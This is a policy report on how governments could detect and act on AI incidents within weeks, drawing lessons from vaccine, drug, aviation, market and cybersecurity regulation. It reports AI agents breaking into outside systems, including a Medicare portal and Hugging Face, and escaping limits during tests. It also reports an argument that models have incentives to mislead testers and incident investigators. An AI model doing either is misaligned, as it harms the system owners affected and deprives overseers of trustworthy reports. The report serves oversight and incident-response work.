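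The federal government does sometimes act despite its reluctance. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the White House considered requiring a review before companies release their most capable models, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. Yet on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government used existing export-control powers to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS.

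## How did aviation, medicine and finance come to act on warnings within weeks?

Regulators of vaccines, aircraft and stock markets have sometimes acted within days or weeks of a warning. Lawmakers had usually decided beforehand who could act and how, though new laws in these fields take as long to write as anywhere else. The table also includes one slow case, the painkiller Vioxx.

| Case | Who reports | Who analyses | Who can act | How long it took |
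|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | Doctors, patients, manufacturer | Two federal health agencies | The same agencies | 45 days from authorisation to pause |
| Vioxx, 2000–2004 | Doctors, patients, manufacturer | Drug regulator and manufacturer | Drug regulator, or manufacturer by withdrawing the drug | 22 months from trial result to label warning, 51 to withdrawal |
| Aviation near misses | Pilots, controllers, mechanics | NASA | Aviation regulator, airports | Five working days to a first reading |
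| Airbus A320, 2025 | Airline | Manufacturer | Aviation regulators | 29 days from event to emergency order |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | Airline, crash investigators | Manufacturer and regulator | Aviation regulators | 9 days from first crash to emergency order |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Nobody has to, because exchanges record every trade | Exchanges and market regulator | Exchanges, under rules the regulator approves | 35 days from crash to new rule |
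| Exploited software flaws | Researchers, security firms | Federal cybersecurity agency | The same agency, over other federal agencies | Usually two weeks to repair a recent flaw |

### Six clots in 6.8 million doses

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, recommended that clinics stop using it. The agencies had received six reports of a rare clot in the veins of the brain, combined with low blood platelets, after more than 6.8 million doses, or less than one case per million doses (CDC and FDA, 2021).

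Six cases were enough to stand out because this combination was so rare. Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* that doctors in Europe had already described similar clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine. The announcement was also useful because doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients.

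The agencies then used the pause to gather evidence. According to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021), a committee of outside experts met the next day and again on 23 April. By then reviewers had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, among 7.98 million doses. The rate was highest among women aged 18 to 49, at 7.0 cases per million doses, compared with 0.9 among older women and zero among men.

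The committee compared these figures with the illness the vaccine would prevent. A million doses given to women under 50 would cause about seven clotting cases and prevent 297 hospital admissions over a month. In women aged 50 and over, the same number of doses would cause one case and prevent 2,454 admissions. Ten days after the pause began, the committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination with a warning. The four who voted against wanted stronger wording about the risk to younger women.

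Lifting the pause was easier than restoring people's willingness to take this vaccine, which fell from 49% before the pause to 19% six days into it. Surveys gave conflicting results on whether confidence in COVID-19 vaccines generally had also fallen. Two other vaccines were available throughout, so the pause left few people without protection, but it was harder on homeless and housebound people, for whom clinics had favoured a single-dose vaccine.

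All 15 cases reached the agencies through a national reporting system, which depends on somebody suspecting the vaccine and sending in a form. In active surveillance, researchers instead search records that doctors, hospitals or insurers already keep, and check whether an illness is more common among people who received a product. Waiting for reports was good enough in April 2021 because the clots were so unusual, but it works much less well when the harm looks like an ordinary illness.

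### Vioxx: a harm that looked ordinary

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was protective.

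In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems with the drug. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the agency to ask for further safety trials, but it did not. A warning appeared on the label in April 2002. In September 2004 a trial with a placebo group confirmed the danger, and Merck withdrew the drug that month, more than four years after the first result.

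Over 80 million people took Vioxx (rofecoxib). Many were elderly, and heart attacks are common at that age, so a doctor had little reason to blame the drug when a patient had one. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tested whether British medical records could have revealed the heart attack risk sooner. They cite an estimate that voluntary reporting misses more than 90% of serious drug reactions.

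The researchers found about 3,200 Vioxx users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. For each patient, they compared Vioxx use in the three months before the event with use in earlier three-month periods. Comparing patients with themselves controls for traits that stay constant, such as sex or inherited risk. The link became statistically clear after two years of sales with this method, and after three years with a more conventional comparison with other Vioxx users.

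The researchers knew which drug and which illnesses to examine, but a regulator in 2001 would not have. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The risk was 18% higher in the comparison with other users and 83% higher in the comparison within patients. Growing sales may explain part of the gap, since people are more likely to be taking a new drug later in the period whether or not it harms them. If the two-year estimate is roughly right, the records could have provided a warning in May 2001, eleven months before the label changed.

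The FDA's main problem was ambiguous evidence, which it did too little to clarify. In 2007 Congress made this easier by letting the agency order new studies and safety warnings for drugs already on sale, and by telling it to build a system for searching health records.

### Reports from pilots

Aviation regulators also try to learn from near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

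The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for such a system but asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the programme. NASA began taking reports in April 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They remove anything that could identify the person and eventually destroy the original. If a report reveals a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. For example, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots found hard to identify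 in bad weather.

To encourage reporting, the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has issued over 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280, so most of the work is reading reports that lead to no alert. NASA has no authority to correct a hazard itself.

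That limit matters less than whether the regulator uses the data it has. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The magazine *Flying* reports that data from October 2021 to December 2024 had shown more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aircraft there, 85 of them extremely close. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA did not analyse such data sufficiently or act in time.

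After an earlier near miss, a working group of local air traffic controllers recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA closed part of the route only after the crash. The agency already had the data, the power to act and a simple first step available, but apparently nobody was required to review the figures by a set date and decide whether to act.

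### Emergency orders for aircraft

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to the owners of a type of aircraft. The FAA can issue one if it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It can do this before a crash investigation is finished, and in an emergency it can use the "good cause" exception to take public comments after issuing the directive.

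Aviation's system for acting on warnings worked well for the Airbus A320. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue flight had a problem that Airbus traced to intense solar radiation, which could corrupt data the flight controls needed. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) told airlines to take immediate precautions, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency made them compulsory the same day. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the modification, according to Airbus.

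Airbus, the company responsible, spent most of the 29 days on the analysis. The weakness came from a software update, as many AI faults do. EASA, the European aviation regulator, says it later replaced its emergency order with one that had gone through public consultation and offered airlines other ways to comply. The consultation improved the rule and did not delay the repair, which the emergency order had already required.

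The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a fast order can still fail. The first crash, Lion Air Flight 610, happened on 29 October 2018 (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2020). The aircraft's MCAS system, which could push the nose down automatically, relied on a single sensor, and that sensor was faulty.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual on what pilots should do if the nose kept dropping. The FAA estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft. The directive did not require any software changes, and the FAA called it "interim action" but set no date for further action.

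The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that in December the FAA estimated there would be more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected a fix by July 2019.

A rough calculation suggests why that might have seemed acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, spread evenly, is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying, so the chance of another crash in the eight months before the fix would have been at most 3%. But the analysis assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance would rise to about 25%.

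Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, long enough to lose the aircraft. The expected response time in FAA guidance is about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the result.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 123 days after the directive, killing all 157 people on board. The next day the FAA (2019) said it had no data from the new investigation to act on. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), after China and the EU had done so. A later government review found that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. HSToday reports that the review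 called for the FAA to document how it makes such decisions.

The FAA could issue the directive in nine days because it required so little of Boeing. The directive relied on pilots to make up for a design fault, much as Tesla's Autopilot relied on drivers, and it did not require the FAA to reconsider when the agency's own analysis predicted more crashes.

### Trading pauses after the flash crash

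On 6 May 2010 the prices of many American shares and funds collapsed and recovered within minutes. On 10 June the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, approved a rule to interrupt such falls. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes. Exchanges could start applying the rule on 11 June.

The exchanges and FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, proposed the rule together, so the SEC did not have to draft it. The SEC invited comments about two weeks after the crash. The exchanges and FINRA knew what their computers could do, and they too benefited from an orderly market. They also didn't wait for a full explanation of the crash. The SEC and the futures regulator published their joint report on the causes on 30 September, almost four months after the pauses began.

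The pause was easy to accept because it was short and only a trial. It covered only the large companies in the S&P 500 index and was due to expire on 10 December, with adjustments along the way, according to The Trade's *SEC approves circuit breakers for immediate start*. In September the SEC extended the pause to more companies and some funds. It later approved a replacement that keeps trades within a price band, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*.

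The five weeks were also needed only once. After that, a sudden fall in a covered share paused trading in it within moments, without an official having to decide anything. Such a fall is a pre-agreed trigger, a condition fixed in advance that sets off a specified response.

### Deadlines for software flaws

Software security relies on deadlines more than on regulators. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and sets a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The maker has to fix the flaw before that date, because attackers will also read the publication. Publishing an unrepaired flaw can hurt users, so the deadline works best when makers expect it and meet it.

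The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are already using and that have a clear remedy. Its November 2021 order usually gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with a recent flaw on the list and six months for an older one. Private companies can use the list but don't have to follow it.

The agency can move quickly because it needs evidence of only one real attack and does not have to estimate how much damage a flaw will do. The requirement for a clear remedy would be harder to meet with AI. A programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines, but retraining a model to stop it from deceiving people may only make the deception rarer.

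### Counting uses and attributing harm

Four conditions recur in the fast cases: the number of uses is known, there is data the company doesn't control, someone already has the power to act, and the first step is easy to reverse. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

The CDC could calculate a rate from six cases because it knew how many doses clinics had given. Aviation regulators likewise know how many aircraft of each type are flying. For AI, an authority has to get the equivalent figure from the developer, and the obstacle to this is more legal than technical.

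Frequent releases cause a harder problem because they spread cases of the same harm across several versions of a model. The vaccine was the same product in April as in March, so every case added to the same total. If a model caused harm at the rate of those first clots, six in 6.8 million uses, and the uses were divided equally among five versions, each version would have about one case and none would stand out. An authority could combine the cases only if somebody had tested whether the versions shared the fault.

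Popular chatbots have so many users that even one version can produce enough cases within days, but it is hard to show that the chatbot caused them. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot might have happened anyway, as might a heart attack in an elderly Vioxx patient. Researchers would have to link chats to medical records, which raises serious privacy problems. The method that compared Vioxx patients with themselves works best for sudden events after a short exposure, so it would be poorly suited to long relationships with chatbots.

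Other AI harms are more like the rare clot. When an agent logs in to a stranger's server, both sides may have records of it, and a single case is enough to show that something went wrong. Regulators could probably act on such break-ins much faster than on psychological harm.

### Who holds the evidence, and who can use it

Doctors see patients, airlines fly the aircraft and exchanges record the trades, so manufacturers and traders can't easily hide a failure. Airbus analysed the fault in its own aircraft, but JetBlue's crew had been aboard when it happened. The most dangerous gap in the 737 MAX case was that a simulator result stayed inside Boeing. Much of the evidence about AI also stays inside the companies that build it.

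Drug regulators get data from companies by controlling access to the market. Companies run the clinical trials themselves, but Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains that they would run fewer rigorous ones if the FDA could not keep a drug off the market (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues, *AI Testing and Evaluation*). Approval is slow and expensive, and it did not keep Vioxx off the market. Neither the EU nor the three American states with frontier AI laws require a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

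NASA's system offers a way to get information from employees instead, but it would have to be adapted for AI, because pilots report partly to protect their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so protection against dismissal or a lawsuit would matter more than immunity from a regulator's fine.

The legal test for action matters as much as the power to order it. The FAA could order a change before it knew everything about the crash, whereas NHTSA spent most of its 851-day Autopilot investigation establishing that the design encouraged inattention. The vaccine pause didn't require an order, because clinics followed the agencies' recommendation. Thousands of businesses probably wouldn't stop using an AI agent on a recommendation alone, since most aren't used to taking safety advice from a regulator.

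Reversible steps are often easier to take with AI than in aviation. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often suspend a feature or restore an earlier version within hours, whereas fixing aircraft can require sending mechanics to thousands of them. Developers can't do this for models that people have downloaded, and it is more disruptive when customers have no substitute ready.

A small first step is safe only if someone must review it soon. The vaccine committee met the day after the pause began, and the trading rule had an expiry date. The 737 MAX directive had neither a prompt review meeting nor an expiry date.

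## How could findings from AI systems reach regulators within weeks?

In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then emailed an inbox meant for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

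A duty to send an early, incomplete notice would have saved most of that month. A staffed address for AI incidents would also have helped, since a warning sent to a public inbox can sit unread. Most of the mechanisms below already exist somewhere, usually in voluntary or partial form.

| Mechanism | Lag it mainly shortens | Where it exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports with legal protection | Disclosure | US aviation; voluntary US channels for AI | Companies may report to escape liability |
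| Logs and identifiable agents | Detection and disclosure | Voluntary US practices | Downloaded models can run without either |
| Independent investigation | Decision | Air accidents; occasionally AI | Slow, and dependent on the company's records |
| Reports from deployers, users and researchers | Detection | Frontier AI laws in three US states | Many reports of uneven quality |
| Regular usage data | Decision | Card payment data in the UK | Too coarse to reveal a single fault |
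| One intake point | Disclosure and decision | US cybersecurity, in part | Backlogs, and a target for spies |
| Government testing | Detection | UK and US | Testers cannot give orders |
| Confidential briefing | Disclosure | US, for weaknesses in cryptography | Outsiders cannot check it |

### Near misses and the fear of self-incrimination

Two of the seven recommendations GovAI made in September 2026 would extend what companies have to report to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the year's known break-ins began. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the unauthorised internet access that one of its teams saw in late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

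Engineers need a definition of a near miss that they can apply. The voluntary US guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines one as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". That could cover many events. The guidance tells developers to expect agents to exploit security weaknesses frequently, so a large developer might have near misses every day. It advises companies to set severity scores but leaves further work on them for later. In the meantime, an authority could avoid much of the reporting overload by asking for individual reports only when an agent reached or nearly reached somebody else's systems, and for monthly counts of the rest.

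The agencies could also describe control incidents more consistently. When the NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it described them as actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. An engineer who read only the announcement might leave out the cases that give the earliest warning.

Near misses are easy to hide, and companies fear that a candid report will become evidence against them. Hoefer points out that both plaintiffs and prosecutors could use it. In the United States, the main anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access. Fischer and Presta note that under this requirement there is no clear culprit when an agent acts by itself. A report admitting that staff had watched agents escape and let the test continue might supply some of the proof of intent.

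GovAI proposes piloting a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Protecting only the report seems better than protecting the whole event. A court could not use the company's own account against it, but the underlying logs and emails would remain available as evidence. If the safe harbour covered the whole event, people harmed by the agent could lose their right to compensation, and companies might report mainly to gain immunity. The protection should lapse if the company reports late or omits facts it knew, and it should extend to employees, who may have more to fear than the company does.

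### Connecting an agent to the company behind it

Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI had connected the incident to its own agents. To make such connections faster, GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and rules on what data developers must preserve.

An agent could present a signed identifier whenever it connects to another system, so the other system's log would show whom to contact. This would work for ordinary mistakes, such as the visa form case. But an agent that has escaped its limits may connect without the identifier, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove it.

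Records on the developer's side are harder to avoid. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies route an agent's necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. If a website's operator reports a strange login at 14:02, the developer can search the gateway's log for that minute and the site's address. The agencies also recommend discarding infrastructure after a single test, so the company has to store the logs elsewhere to keep them.

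A preservation rule needs to include how long companies must keep the logs. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and could do so only because it still had the records, which it would have deleted under a 90-day limit. A year seems reasonable for records of what agents did during tests. Keeping customers' conversations intrudes more on privacy, so for those a company could keep only the time, the model version and the outside systems the agent contacted.

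### Independent investigators

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI voluntarily allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate. GovAI notes that such investigations identified concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It wants independent investigations to be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants developers to draw up plans to fix failures, with follow-up checks and a way to share the lessons across the industry.

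Investigations would mainly shorten the decision lag, because officials would start with an account that someone outside the company had checked. But they would lengthen the disclosure lag if companies waited for the results before reporting. METR and Redwood Research published 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, which was quick for an investigation but far too slow for a first notice.

Investigators also need evidence that the model can't distort. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods to minimise this. An investigator can ask a model why it did something but should put more trust in network logs. Matias and Zhang also call for strong standards on conflicts of interest. Such standards would matter most when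 the company under investigation chooses the investigator.

### Reports from everyone else, and figures on use

A developer can't report what happens on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang wrote their memo in response to New York's RAISE Act, which they consider an important step but poorly suited to agents and open models (those anyone can download). They count hundreds of thousands of agent tools in circulation by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were built for unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer.

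They therefore propose that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including deployers, and that the law should judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used, rather than by the computing power used to train it. The first change looks more practical, because companies usually know whether they host or use an agent. The second would be difficult, because a developer knows how much computing power it used, but lawyers could disagree about how autonomous an email agent is.

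Deployers and users will report only if reporting is easy. Matias and Zhang want the state to build infrastructure that makes it easier. This could start with a short form for recording what the agent did, when, and in which product. Outside researchers could attach a test that others can repeat. The reports might still overwhelm an office, especially if people use AI to write them. Grouping them by product and type of failure would help, since fifty complaints about the same agent need only one investigation. But according to the memo, AI has no standards for incident reports, so the groups would be unreliable at first.

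Officials need usage figures to judge whether fifty complaints are many or few. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should combine information on how companies integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and other effects follow.

The data have to arrive on a regular schedule, before anyone needs them. When a report comes in on a random day, the latest monthly figures are on average about two weeks old and the latest quarterly figures about six weeks old, plus the time needed to compile them. Aggregates are easier to share than logs because they reveal little about customers. However, they would not have exposed the furniture shop's leak.

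### One address for every report

The US is already building a single intake point for reports of attacks on critical infrastructure. Operators will have to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress passed the law in 2022, but CISA missed its statutory deadline for the detailed rule. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

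An intake point for AI could take just as long to set up if it needed a new statute and a detailed rule. A voluntary one could open much sooner. The existing channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA are a start, but a company in a hurry needs only one recipient.

CISA has improved its existing form without waiting for the rule. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes that remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first. The form also asks for more detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This shared vocabulary lets analysts see when two victims are describing the same attack. A similar catalogue for AI might include "used a credential it found" and "submitted a live form during a test".

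Every extra question on an incident report takes time to answer, and the answer takes time to read. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting to specific public purposes. By that standard, the first notice about an AI incident should contain what officials need to warn others and decide which regulator should handle it. The developer can explain how it trained the model in a later report.

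The intake point should forward reports without investigating them, or it will become another queue. The furniture shop would fill in one form, and the office would send it to the data protection authority the same day. This would save the shop work only if the authority accepted the form as meeting its own legal requirement. The same issue has come up in cybersecurity. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new incident reporting rule into existing requirements.

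A central office would also hold a list of weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed, which foreign intelligence services would want to obtain. The safest way to limit the harm from a leak is to collect less. The first notice can leave out the technical steps, and the company can keep the full logs until a named investigator asks for them.

### Testing institutes can find problems before anyone reports them

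A government that tests models itself doesn't depend on a company to report the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded to give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and had studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The Zero Energy result shows how quickly findings can reach regulators. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not yet on sale, from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published the result on 1 December, 18 days after the tests ended. Ministers could have heard sooner, because the institute is part of the government. The institute was this fast because it had prepared. Constantin reports that it spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute could reuse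 the network to test each new model, but once a model solves it in every completed run, it can't be used to measure how much better the next model is.

The result also supported OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. An outside check of a company's rating is useful to a regulator even when it confirms the rating. But OpenAI launched the model a few days after the tests ended, and the institute could not have ordered a delay.

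Testers can also cause incidents. During a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised attacks entirely in simulation, using language models to simulate the outside world so that no action could reach a real system. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

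The American counterpart is part of NIST and likewise can't order a company to change a model. It was still called CAISI in May 2026, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented the government's plan to add AI to existing incident response procedures. By October it had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It wrote the voluntary guidance with CISA and a separate AI security centre at the NSA. Working with them gives it a route to people who defend real networks, much as the British institute has through the National Cyber Security Centre.

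Neither institute can test for everything. Laboratory tests are a good way to find out whether a model can break into a network, but they reveal little about how months of conversation with a model affect a lonely teenager.

### A confidential warning about encryption

Some findings are too dangerous to publish straight away. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods on which internet security relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind these methods and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which specify newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

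The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when it called for a faster move to the newer methods. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

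The case for secrecy here is about as strong as it could be, because an attacker could use the details at once, while organisations will need months or years to replace the affected cryptography. Anthropic had been open when the details posed less danger. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two algorithms, because the attacks didn't affect any system in use.

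The confidential route still has serious weaknesses. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check what "promptly" means. They mention telling only the US government, though other countries rely on the same cryptography. The NSA, which led the call to switch, both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness quiet. Nor did secrecy prevent alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and the government tried to calm them.

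The company could give an auditor or a parliamentary committee a sealed record of the dates on which it discovered and reported the finding. The auditor or committee would publish only the number of days between them.

### What incident databases are good for

Public databases collect AI incidents from many countries. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database both rely mainly on news reports. They can show that a type of harm is becoming more common, or at least that journalists are covering it more. They are too slow for urgent warnings, because an incident has to reach the news first, and they usually lack the model version and the logs.

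A regulator could compare its own reports with a news database to estimate how many incidents it isn't told about. Suppose it receives reports of 40 incidents in a year, the database lists 30, and 12 appear in both. The regulator has then received reports of 12 of the database's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it receives reports of the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, and about 42 of them appear on neither list.

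That is probably an underestimate, because a company is more likely to report an incident that is already in the news. This increases the overlap and makes the authority's coverage look better than it is. But even a rough figure would show whether a year with few reports also had few incidents.

### A 28-day schedule

The schedule below combines these mechanisms for a serious incident that poses no immediate danger to life. Its dates are proposals, counted from when the incident occurs.

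| Day | Step | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Record the agent's actions as they happen | Company running the agent |
| 7 | Find the event through an alert or a weekly check of the logs | That company's monitoring team |
| 8 | Preserve the logs and identify the model version | That company's incident officer |
| 10 | Warn those affected and send a one-page notice to the intake point | That company's incident officer |
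| 11 | Check for duplicates and forward the notice to the sector regulator and the testing institute | Duty officer at the intake point |
| 12 | Name an official to handle the case and request missing facts | Sector regulator |
| 17 | Send the relevant logs and usage figures | Developer and deployer |
| 25 | Try to reproduce the behaviour on the current model | Testing institute |
| 28 | Deliver the file, with any gaps marked | Duty officer at the intake point |

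The regulator hears of the event on day 11 and has a usable file on day 28. Each step has a single date, and the file should go to the next step on that date even if something is missing. Otherwise one slow answer would delay every later step. The company's lawyers get two days to read a one-page notice, which should be enough if the safe harbour protects the notice.

OpenAI came close to the first part of this schedule in the Hugging Face case. Counting from the break-in, its alert came on day 8 and its announcement on day 10. The later steps are less certain. The AI Security Institute needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but if it had to build a new test environment first, it would miss the day 25 deadline by months. In that case, it should say so and let the file go ahead.

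Detection is the hardest step to guarantee. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip, so its case would have been more than two months behind schedule before anyone could report it. Checking a random sample works well for common faults. If 212 of every 10,000 emails from the furniture shop's agent had gone to the wrong person, an employee who compared 100 random emails a week with the customer records would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one in the first week. If only one email in a million had gone to the wrong person, the chance would have been about 0.01%, and the shop would have had to rely on automatic checks or a complaint.

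The schedule also assumes that a known company is running the agent. If someone releases a worm that runs on downloaded models, nobody will take responsibility for the first four steps. The first notice would have to come from a victim or a security researcher, and the 28 days would start when one of them realised what had happened.

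## How could governments act within weeks without acting on false alarms?

On day 28 of the schedule above, the regulator has a file with some gaps. If it waits to fill them all, the delay returns to months, and an ordinary new rule would take years. If it acts at once, it may shut down a safe product. It can limit both risks by using powers it already holds and starting with steps that do little damage if the warning is wrong.

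### Powers that need no new rule

| Tool | Who holds it today | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on existing law | Any regulator whose law already covers the harm | Cannot create new duties |
| Information order | EU AI Office, data protection authorities, US Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | The product stays in use |
| Permit condition | California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for driverless cars | General-purpose models need no permit in the EU or the three US states with frontier laws |
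| Interim measure | EU AI Office, for general-purpose models; data protection authorities, for personal data | Needs urgency and, for the AI Office, an apparent breach of the law |
| Emergency order | US government, through export controls; aviation regulators, for aircraft | Few such powers were written for AI |
| Rule that expires unless renewed | Legislatures, and agencies that can make rules | Somebody has to review it in time |
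| Pre-agreed trigger | Stock exchanges, for trading; AI companies, voluntarily | Covers only events that somebody foresaw |

Regulators can issue guidance fastest when an existing law already covers the case, as with the New Hampshire robocall. They can also open a case under a related law. Help Net Security notes that in January 2026 the European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, over sexualised images made with its Grok tool. The AI Act's own ban on systems that generate such images without consent did not take effect until 2 December.

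Regulators can also issue information orders quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was 22 days after it gained the power to send them and 34 days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

The strongest quick power in the table comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It allows interim measures against the developer of a general-purpose model, including keeping the model off the market, before the Commission opens formal proceedings. These measures require both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and a "prima facie" infringement, meaning that the law appears on first examination to have been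 broken. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

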